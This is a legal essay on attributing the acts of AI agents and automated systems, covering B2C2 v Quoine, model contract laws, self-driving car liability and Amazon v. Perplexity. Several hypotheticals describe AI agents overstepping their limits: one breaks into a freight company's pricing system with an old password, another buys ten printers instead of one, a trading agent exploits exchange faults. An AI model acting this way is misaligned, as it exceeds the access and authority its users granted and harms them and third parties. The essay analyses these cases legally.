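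Boonen passed this test. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a sale at that price was unlikely and had not considered in detail what might cause one. The majority wrote that he would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" of events to know of the mistake. The majority also doubted that Pulsar had made the right kind of mistake. Pulsar had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but the two programs had produced the price they were designed to produce.

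The test favours programmers who do not think carefully. Boonen did better in court because he had given little thought to who might pay 10 bitcoin for one ether. The words "ought to have known" limit this advantage, but they help the mistaken party only if the other side also behaved unconscionably.

### What a trader would have thought

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, thought the majority had ignored the most important evidence, how the trades looked to anyone who saw them. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have had to conclude that the trades resulted from a fundamental error. Boonen's company had recognized the error as soon as it saw the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and people who use them do not accept every result unconditionally.

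The majority considered it artificial to imagine a human inspecting the trades, because the parties had chosen a way of trading that gave them no final review and had not bargained for one. Mance replied that people could always have written a better contract, and that the law of mistake exists partly because they often do not. He also did not think Quoine's carelessness settled the matter, since the same trades could have resulted from a mouse eating the cable that linked Quoter to the exchange.

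Certainty is the best argument for the majority's approach. B2C2's software resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, and markets would work badly if every surprising price could lead to a lawsuit. Mance allowed for this by making the trades voidable instead of void, so that a court could refuse to undo them if that would harm an innocent buyer. His approach seems fairer for a price 250 times too high, but it would be much harder to apply to a price 30% too high, which could be an error or ordinary volatility.

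### When nobody chose the price

The majority could work backward from the trades to Boonen's mind because his program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The judgment adds that the program could not develop its own responses to changing conditions. This is a separate property, and it matters more. A large language model can be deterministic if its operator removes the randomness from its choice of words, but it may still give an answer that nobody chose. A program that adds a small random amount to each price is not deterministic, but its author knows how it will behave. B2C2's price could be traced to Boonen because he had put the number 10 in the program.

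Suppose instead that an AI trading agent discovers that it can profit by offering ether at 10 bitcoin whenever an exchange malfunctions. Its developer has never considered such trades, and its user has told it only to make money. Under the majority's test, a court would find no guilty knowledge and the trades would stand, even though it would find such knowledge if a programmer had set the same trap. The autonomy claim would succeed, with the unusual result that the agent's user would keep a profit.

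The trial judge had expected the law to develop for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's law of mistake, calls this difficulty the "Black Box Problem". A court could partly solve it by relying on the majority's wording, which covers the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer's. It could ask what the user told the agent to do, what its logs recorded, and whether the user kept it running after a suspiciously large profit. Mance's test would need less adjustment because it does not depend on how the software reached its price.

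### The statutes

American legislators decided early that software can make contracts. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The act's official comments anticipate programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and leave courts free to extend the definition of "electronic agent" to them.

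The parallel federal provision, in the E-Sign Act of 2000, prevents anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The federal act does not explain when an action is attributable. The comments to the state act give the example of a person's computer that orders goods within particular parameters, which leaves some room to argue about a purchase outside them.

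The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) covers attribution in more detail. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted it in July 2024 as a template for national laws, so it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on whose act a system's output is. Otherwise, it is the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a court cannot decide differently solely because the outcome was unexpected. If several people could be that person, the official guide published with the law suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

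The Model Law also covers ending a contract. Under Article 7, the notice that the catering wholesaler's agent sent to the packaging supplier would be the wholesaler's own, even though nobody at the firm had expected it. Under Article 10, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a failure to obey the law, and the guide extends this to a failure to perform a contract. This is close to California's bar on claiming that an AI system acted on its own.

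Article 8, which countries may leave out, deals with unexpected actions. It stops the other party from relying on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The rule covers learning systems as well as programming errors and interference by outsiders.

Article 8 might have changed the result in Singapore. Pulsar could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market price, and any trader who saw the order would have realized this. But B2C2's staff did not see it until morning, and the article does not specify whether a party "should have known" something that only its software could have detected at the time. UNCITRAL considered a general rule for inferring a person's state of mind from the design of a system and the circumstances of its use, but decided to leave the matter to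 judges.

### Ten printers

A father tells his shopping agent to buy one printer for under $300, for his children's homework. The agent, which is allowed to use the shop's website, buys ten at $290 each, and the shop charges his card $2,900.

The buyer almost certainly has a contract with the shop. Under Section 14, a contract can form even if no human reviewed the order, and the order counts as his because he gave the agent his card and told it to shop. The Hangzhou court rejected a chatbot's promise because the developer had not authorized the chatbot to make one. That reasoning would help the buyer little, since he did authorize purchases and his complaint is about the number.

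A human assistant with the same instruction would have had no actual authority to buy ten printers, but might have had apparent authority. The rule on apparent authority does not strictly apply to software, though a court could borrow its reasoning. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the rule puts the risk on the principal, who is responsible for managing how much authority an agent appears to have. The shop saw a valid card and an ordinary order, so it had no more reason to suspect a limit of one printer than Edison's singers had to suspect a limit on their fees. Agency law also protects outsiders through an implied warranty that makes an agent who lacks authority pay for their loss, but this is useless against software, which has no money.

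The result could change if the shop could see the limit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a business currently cannot tell whether a customer authorized the agent it is dealing with, or how far the agent's authority goes. The paper proposes that businesses admit only registered agents. If the father's agent carried a credential stating "one printer, under $300", the shop could hardly claim it believed the agent was free to buy ten.

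Mistake is a weak argument for the father. He avoids one of Pulsar's problems, because his mistake concerns quantity, which is a term of the contract. But the shop did not know of the mistake, and an order for ten printers at a fair price does not suggest one, because small offices buy that many. He would probably lose under both Mance's test and the majority's, and Article 8 would not help him. American courts may also release a mistaken party when enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, but that is hard to argue about printers he can probably return.

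Small changes to the facts could make the father's case much stronger. Suppose the shop's website was slow and the agent, thinking each attempt had failed, placed ten orders for one printer within a minute. Anyone looking at the list would suspect a fault, so Article 8 might apply. Or suppose a bug in the shop's software had raised the price to $72,500, which is 250 times $290, and the agent had paid it. Mance would let the father cancel. The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal might not, unless somebody at the shop had planned to exploit such errors or noticed this one before the sale.

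The father might have had a stronger claim if he had made the mistake himself. Under section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an individual who types 10 instead of 1 on a shop's automated website can undo the order if the site gave no chance to correct the error. They must tell the shop promptly, return the goods or follow its instructions, and not have benefited from the goods. But the section covers errors an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and here the father's own agent made the error. Most shops also show a confirmation page, which would defeat the claim in either case.

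Consumer law offers an easier remedy in Europe. A consumer who buys goods online in the European Union or the United Kingdom can generally withdraw within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The father could send back nine printers, or all ten if the shop insisted on treating them as one order, and usually pay only the return postage. This right does not depend on why his agent placed the order or what the shop knew. However, it has exceptions, including hotel bookings for particular dates. If the agent had reserved ten rooms, he would have only the weaker arguments about authority and mistake. The shop might also argue that someone who buys ten printers is running a business and is therefore not a consumer.

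US law gives buyers no general right to withdraw from an online purchase, so an American father depends mainly on the shop's return policy. He could dispute the charge with his card company, but federal law defines unauthorized use of a credit card as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. The card company would probably answer that he had given the agent the card himself.

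### Recovering the loss from the agent's supplier

Suppose the shop takes back nine printers for a 15% restocking fee. The father has lost $391.50 and wants to recover it from the company that supplied the agent. The Model Law leaves such claims to other law. His best claim is probably for breach of contract, since the supplier offered a service that follows instructions and its own logs should contain his request for one printer.

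If an AI agent buys extra printers without its user's approval, the agent supplier's terms may make the user responsible for every purchase or limit what he can recover. American courts often enforce such terms when the only loss is money. His claim would be stronger in the EU, where digital services must meet legal standards of quality and unfair terms do not bind consumers, although he could not use the EU's product liability directive for a purely financial loss. In California, section 1714.46 might stop the supplier from arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it would not override a valid limit on damages.

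The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for legal reform, published model rules in May 2025 that cover the father's contracts with both the shop and the supplier, though they have no legal force. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains that Article 6 would require suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to purchases, or opt out of the assistant entirely. Article 22 would limit how far an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer when it departs from reasonable expectations. Under that rule, the father could say that the order for ten was not his, even if the shop had no reason to suspect a mistake.

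That would move the loss to the shop, which did nothing wrong. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* also cover suppliers' liability to third parties, which could let the shop claim from the supplier. At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a professor at Wuhan University, still questioned whether the rules were fair to traders, and thought some of the liability provisions might burden suppliers too heavily. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that overly rigid duties could hold back innovation. In the printer case, it seems sensible to put the loss on the supplier, which can test the agent and add a confirmation step more easily than thousands of shops can guess what their customers meant.

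The Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act could make some of this binding. As of February 2026, the proposal was due in the last quarter of the year. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, published that month by the think tank CERRE, recommends that the act fill gaps in consumer law and simplify it. The report covers digital contracts and subscriptions, but purchases by AI agents are not one of its five main topics.

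Businesses can agree on their own rules without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft clauses, dated May 28 and not yet approved by the European Law Institute. It gives three alternative definitions of an "unexpected outcome". If an office's agent bought ten printers instead of one, the order would be unexpected under a test of whether the agent had departed from its user's settings. Under a test of whether the agent had gone outside limits in the contract between the office and the shop, the order would be unexpected only if that contract limited quantities. Under a test of reasonable expectations, the shop could argue that the order was not unexpected, because everyone knows agents sometimes get numbers wrong.

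The draft also offers four ways to deal with such an outcome. Under the first, the office is not bound. Under the second, it may object promptly and ask the shop to review the order with it. Under the third, the office is not bound but must give prompt notice, and it may accept the order if it prefers. Under the fourth, the office must give prompt notice and is bound if it does not.

The freedom to accept or reject an agent's unexpected actions could be valuable when prices move. A user whose agent mistakenly bought ten times too much copper could keep the copper if the price rose and disown the purchase if it fell. The requirement of prompt notice limits this opportunity to perhaps a few hours, but B2C2's software resold almost a third of its bitcoin in less than a night. An optional clause in the draft discourages one kind of carelessness by preventing a business from disowning the unexpected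 actions of a system not approved in the contract. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* project runs until March 2027 and is also to produce terms for consumer contracts.

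## Cars that were driving themselves

The law has accepted the claim that an AI system acted on its own most clearly for cars. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person behind the wheel of an approved self-driving car will generally not commit an offense because of the way the car drives. The rule is not yet in force. In the United States, two drivers accepted convictions after cars under software control killed people, and a jury put most of the blame for a third crash on the driver. The drivers in all three American cases were supposed to be watching the road, whereas the British rule protects people who are legally allowed to look away.

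### Two convicted drivers

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Police concluded that Vasquez had been watching a television show, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

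The software could not determine whether Herzberg was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for jaywalkers. It recognized a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Laing reports in The Detroit News that the board also listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its poor supervision of backup drivers and its failure to do enough about their tendency to stop paying attention when the software usually drove well.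 According to Metro Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019), Herzberg's impairment and her decision to cross outside a crosswalk also contributed.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that the conviction would become a misdemeanor if she completed probation. Scholars often cite her case when arguing that the nearest human tends to take the blame when an automated system fails.

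On December 29, 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine driver, was using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system when his Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash in which the driver was using a partially automated driving system. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He faced more than seven years in prison, but Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation* reports that he was sentenced to two years' probation. A later order required him to pay $23,000 in restitution, according to Fortune's *Tesla driver to pay $23K in restitution* (2023).

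Carrier Management (2023) reported that experts took Riad's prosecution as a warning that drivers cannot rely on systems like Autopilot to control the car. The two cases are weak as legal precedent, however. Both defendants gave up their right to a trial, so no jury decided how far the software's mistakes excused them. The prosecutors also did not need to treat the software's acts as the drivers' own, because they charged each driver with neglecting his or her duty to watch the road.

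These driving cases are a poor guide to what would happen to the catering wholesaler's finance manager, whose agent broke into a freight company's pricing system over a weekend. No traffic code required him to watch the agent. A prosecutor would have to find some other duty that he neglected and prove the mental element of a hacking offense.

### A jury divides the blame

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

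Benavides' family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. They argued that Autopilot was defectively designed because drivers could use it on roads it was not made for and it did too little to keep them attentive. They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers properly. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that even the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

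Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, rather than claiming that the car had acted on its own. It pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. Even California's section 1714.46 would have allowed this argument.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

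Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On July 9, 2026, several outside groups filed briefs supporting it. A business coalition objected to what it called a new duty to adopt non-standard safety features, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit were based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million. The appeal appears to be still pending as of early December 2026.

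The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group supporting Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. But McGee's share of the blame does not show how badly Tesla behaved. A company could knowingly sell a dangerous product and still be only a third responsible for a crash in which the driver was looking for his phone. The foundation's stronger objection is that Tesla's conduct was not bad enough to deserve punishment.

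Comparative fault let the jury hold both parties responsible. A criminal court could not have found Vasquez 60% guilty and assigned the other 40% to Uber, although a judge can consider other people's failures when choosing a sentence.

### Permission to look away

Under the British act, the government may authorize a car only if it passes a "self-driving test". The car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in at once. Autopilot would fail because its driver has to keep watching, and so would Uber's test car. So the act would not have protected McGee, Riad or Vasquez.

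An authorization covers particular features of a car and particular places and conditions. A car might pass the test on a dry motorway but not in a snowy village. "Safely" means to an acceptable standard, and the government must set out safety principles aimed at making authorized cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, notes that this standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

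Some authorized cars will need a person who can take over, whom the act calls the "user-in-charge". The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that while the self-driving feature is on, this person must be awake, sober, licensed to drive and in the driving seat. They may take their eyes off the road and use the car's built-in screen, but not their phone.

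If the car misses a temporary speed limit at roadworks, section 47 protects the user-in-charge, who does not commit an offense "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". The protection can continue after she takes control. If the car swerves into the wrong lane and she grabs the wheel, she is not guilty of an offense for a collision that the swerve caused, unless her own driving fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver and contributed to the collision.

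Section 48 lists four exceptions:

- She becomes responsible if the car properly asks her to take over and she has not done so when the time runs out.
- She is responsible for where the car is parked or stopped if she chooses to get out and leave it there.
- She is responsible if the car uses a toll road or enters a charging zone without payment.
- She loses the immunity if she makes the self-driving feature work where it is not authorized by deliberately tampering with the car, or knows that someone else has done so.

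The immunity covers only the car's driving. If she is drunk or has lost her license, she can still be prosecuted for that. She keeps the immunity even if the government has withdrawn the car's authorization, as long as she could not reasonably have known.

Here, unusually, the claim that the system acted on its own is a true affirmative defense. Under section 51, the surveyor must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that her time to take over had not run out. A driver whose car kept no records could have trouble proving this. The government expects cars to record when they start and stop driving themselves, and it is considering requiring that data needed for insurance claims be kept for 39 months.

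### Ten seconds to take over

The car hands over control through a "transition demand", a signal telling the user-in-charge to start driving within a set time. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime. The signal must be noticeable to anyone who might lawfully be in the driving seat, including people with disabilities, and the car must give another alert when the time is up.

The act does not fix the length of this period. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least 10 seconds, after which the car must bring itself to a safe stop. The government's 2025 document describes 10 seconds as an unofficial international benchmark, but a newer draft UN regulation sets no minimum and leaves manufacturers to justify their choice. Ten seconds may be plenty on an empty road but too little for someone who looks up after an hour of reading to find three lanes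 merging into one.

If the surveyor falls asleep and misses the demand, she becomes responsible for what the car does once the period ends, even though she is not driving. But the car must also be able to deal safely with a person who does not respond. If it carries on at 65 miles per hour and hits a barrier, that failure can restore her immunity. She only has to produce enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This seems fair, because she cannot know what the software was doing while she slept.

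### The company that answers for the car

Every authorized car must have an "authorized self-driving entity", usually a company, with general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal. The entity must be of good repute, competent and able to pay. If nobody in the car has to be ready to drive, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with problems.

When the surveyor's car speeds through the roadworks, the government can order the company to prevent similar mistakes, compensate road users or pay a penalty. It can also suspend the authorization. The company gains nothing by saying that the car acted on its own, because these powers depend on whether the car committed a "traffic infraction". A traffic infraction is anything that would be an offense, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person had been in control.

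Some driving offenses depend on what the driver knew or intended, which makes no sense for software. The act therefore requires regulators to imagine a human driver and assume that nothing can be proved about that driver's state of mind. Speeding counts as an infraction because it requires no such proof, but an offense that requires knowledge does not count, so regulators don't have to decide whether a car can know anything.

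The company does not replace the surveyor as the criminal defendant. If an authorized car kills a cyclist through a mistake that nobody concealed, perhaps no one has committed a crime. The harshest criminal penalties are for dishonesty and silence about safety. A company commits an offense if it gives the government false safety information or withholds information it had to provide, unless it proves it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence rises to 14 years if the correct information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. Managers who consented to the company's offense can also be guilty.

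This shifts the focus of criminal law from the few seconds before a crash to the months of testing and reporting before it. If a similar law had applied in Arizona, prosecutors would have asked what Uber told the state about its software's trouble with jaywalkers. They could still have charged Vasquez, because her job was to watch the road.

### Paying the injured

The immunity concerns crime, while the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* deals with compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays for death, injury and most property damage. A road worker hit by the surveyor's car would not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer would also pay for the surveyor's own injuries, although ordinary compulsory insurance does not cover the injuries of a driver who causes a crash.

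The insurer can then recover its money from whoever else is legally liable, such as the manufacturer or another driver. A dispute about why the software failed can therefore take years without delaying the road worker's compensation. The insurer will have to prove a defect, which is difficult, but it can afford experts.

The road worker would receive less if he had stepped into the traffic without looking. To work out the reduction, a court has to compare his fault with someone else's, but the insurer has done nothing wrong. The 2018 act therefore treats the car's behavior as the insurer's fault for this purpose. AI's lack of legal personality is an obstacle to vicarious liability, and Parliament avoided it by naming who should bear the consequences.

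The insurer owes the surveyor nothing if the accident happened entirely because she carelessly let the car drive itself when that was not appropriate. A policy can also exclude an insured person's own losses if that person failed to install an update that was clearly critical to safety.

These insurance rules have been in force since 2021, but they apply only to cars on a government list of automated vehicles. Authorization under the 2024 act is meant to replace that list. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for the full system, including authorization. The consultation on safety principles closed in September 2026, and the government still has to consult on the details of authorization. Until the full system is in place, no British driver can use the immunity, and nobody knows how well courts will handle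 arguments over a few seconds of a car's data.

### California's driverless taxis

California has a new, simpler rule for cars with nobody behind the wheel. Human drivers get tickets for moving violations, but robotaxis mostly had not. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told the Miami Herald that the rule was meant "to address the gap".

Since July 1, 2026, a California police officer who sees an apparent violation by an autonomous vehicle may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) adds that the officer may tell the car's remote operator that the notice is coming. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. The DMV then investigates and decides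 what needs fixing. The Washington Times (2026) reported that if the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the manufacturer's permit.

As in Britain, the company is responsible for what the car did, whether or not anyone had a guilty mind. Threatening the permit is also more effective than imposing a fine, because a small fine means little to a company with a large fleet, while losing the permit would take every car off the road. The notice does not help people the car has injured, who still have to sue under ordinary negligence and product liability rules.

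### Could an AI agent have the same rule?

The wholesaler's finance manager might like an immunity of this kind. He gave his agent a goal and stopped watching, much as the surveyor does when she turns on the self-driving feature. But nobody had tested whether his agent could safely run unsupervised.

Driving is a fairly narrow task that regulators can measure. The consultation on safety principles cites research by Waymo, the robotaxi company, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. An agent told to cut costs has no equivalent measure to crashes per mile. In one weekend it might cancel a contract, answer a warranty question and try an old password. A regulator could learn little about the third from a good record on the first two. An official could approve the agent for listed tasks, as the British government will approve cars for certain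 roads, but users buy general-purpose agents partly because nobody has to list the tasks in advance.

It is also harder to say when the manager was in control. The British government must define how each self-driving feature turns on and off, so that people can tell which feature, if any, is driving at a given moment. The wholesaler's agent works in the same email account as its user, so if the manager rewrites half of a message on Saturday morning and lets the agent send it, the log may not show whose decision it was.

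Many agents ask permission before risky steps, but no general rule sets when they must ask, how long the user has to answer or what the agent must do if no answer comes. The last of these should be easier to settle than it is for a car, because an agent can often wait until Monday. But waiting can also do damage, for example if the agent has moved half the customer records to a new system and deleted the old copies. An agent also cannot ask for help with a problem it has not noticed. If it sees the password as merely a quicker way to compare prices, it will not ask the manager about using it.

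The easiest step for a legislature would be to make a company answerable for the agent. It could require each developer or deployer to register, show that it can pay, and carry insurance. At present no such company answers for the wholesaler's agent, and the developer may try to use its terms to leave the risk with the wholesaler. Immunity for the manager would then free him from blame without giving the freight company anyone else to pursue.

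A developer would probably resist taking responsibility for every task a customer might set. A carmaker, by contrast, knows that its product will drive on roads and can prevent the self-driving feature from starting in snow. It would be more realistic to make a developer responsible for the home heating agent that lowered a teacher's hot water to a dangerous temperature. The developer can test that agent in simulated houses, record when it changes a setting and switch it off remotely. An insurer could estimate the cost of the agent's mistakes, but could hardly do so for an agent with access to a company's entire email account and instructions to save money.

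## Whose act it is: Amazon v. Perplexity and Mobley v. Workday

Under Britain's new law, a named company will be responsible for each self-driving car. No law names such a company for other AI systems, so courts have to decide whose act it is when one of these systems does something. Two federal courts in California have treated the software's developer differently. In Amazon v. Perplexity, an appeals court held that when a shopping agent enters Amazon's website, the user is probably the one entering, not the agent's developer. In Mobley v. Workday, a trial judge held that a software company could be liable for turning down job applicants on behalf of the employers that used its software.

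Perplexity and Workday each argued that their software only helped customers do what they had chosen to do, which is nearly the opposite of claiming that the software acted on its own. A developer has good reason to avoid calling its system independent, because that makes the customer look less responsible for the result and the developer more responsible. California's section 1714.46 does not prevent the companies' argument, since it allows evidence of another person's fault.

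### How Comet shops

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It works much like Google Chrome but has an optional AI agent, the Assistant. Suppose a user who has logged into her Amazon account asks the Assistant to buy dog food. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page in her browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, which the Assistant carries out in her browser. Amazon's servers exchange data only with her computer.

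Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity decided not to have the Assistant identify itself through a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon recognize and block it. Amazon still blocked the Assistant at first, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string.

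In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon's lawyer, Kaba, accused Perplexity of using AI agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites. Amazon sued a few days later, arguing that a trespass was no less unlawful because it involved "code rather than a lockpick" (complaint quoted in MLex, *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI*, 2025). Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon had launched its own AI agents in 2025.

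Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US hacking statute) and a similar California law. The federal act punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorization and obtains information from it. Victims can sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year. Amazon counted as a loss the hours its employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet.

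On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring the Assistant from Amazon customers' accounts until the case ended. She had indicated that it was a close call. She held that Amazon's refusal overrode the users' permission, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains. She relied on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that had sent promotional messages through Facebook with its users' consent and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the injunction while Perplexity appealed.

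### Two uses of autonomy

On appeal, Amazon relied on the Assistant's independence. Perplexity itself had said that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". The user says what she wants but does not choose each click. Amazon argued that the clicks were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed them. It contrasted the Assistant with Apple's Safari browser, which passively displays pages.

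Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in a shopper's address at checkout. It argued that the Assistant was "mere computer software" with no intent apart from what the user directed, so any intent belonged to the user.

Both arguments are strained. A user who asks for cheap dog food has not chosen a brand or a seller, so those choices are not really hers, but nobody at Perplexity made them either. Amazon needed "autonomous" to mean independent of the user but not of Perplexity, because if the Assistant had been independent of both, its clicks would have been no more Perplexity's than the user's.

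The judges seemed skeptical of Perplexity at the June 11 hearing but struggled with both sides' arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity's Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). Less than eight weeks later, all three ruled for Perplexity.

### Who enters the store

WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking statute, to AI agents. Judge Milan Smith wrote the August 4 opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026).

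Smith first read "whoever" in the statute to mean a person, citing a dictionary and a definition from the firearms chapter of the federal criminal code. He wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Restatement takes a similar view of computer programs. Under Smith's reading, the Assistant could not be the one who had accessed Amazon's computers, but Perplexity could, since the definition includes companies. Smith therefore had to ask whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to access them.

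The Supreme Court had held in 2021 that "access" means entering a computer system or a part of one. Smith found the clearest account of who entered what in a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote with Mozilla and others (EFF, 2026). According to the brief, only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers. Smith concluded that the user enters the store with the Assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves amount to entry. He distinguished the Power Ventures decision because the judges in that case had assumed access without discussing it.

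Perplexity can be compared to a man who guides a friend through a warehouse by phone and has not entered it himself. The comparison favors Perplexity, but it is imperfect because the friend decides whether to take each step, while Comet's user may be away from the computer while the Assistant clicks.

Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The rule applied even though Amazon's suit was civil, because the statute's words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. He added that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, its users might be guilty of helping. He doubted that Congress meant to criminalize shopping with an AI agent.

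However, if the user is the one who enters, she becomes the main actor rather than a possible accomplice. In comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), Goldman asks where this leaves users and whether Amazon could sue them instead. The user is probably safe under the hacking statute because she has an account, and the Ninth Circuit has long refused to treat a breach of a website's terms, on its own, as hacking. But Smith did not decide whether her access was authorized, and he noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through those terms. It might, for instance, close her account.

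The ruling on California's statute is less convincing. That statute also covers a person who "causes" a computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's instructions seem to do this. Smith replied briefly that the question was still which person had accessed the computer or caused the access, and that the user had, but the user and Perplexity could both have caused it.

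### What remains of Amazon's case

"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", Smith wrote. He limited the holding to "access" on the evidence before him and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. He also left open whether different evidence might show that Perplexity controls the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself enters Amazon's servers.

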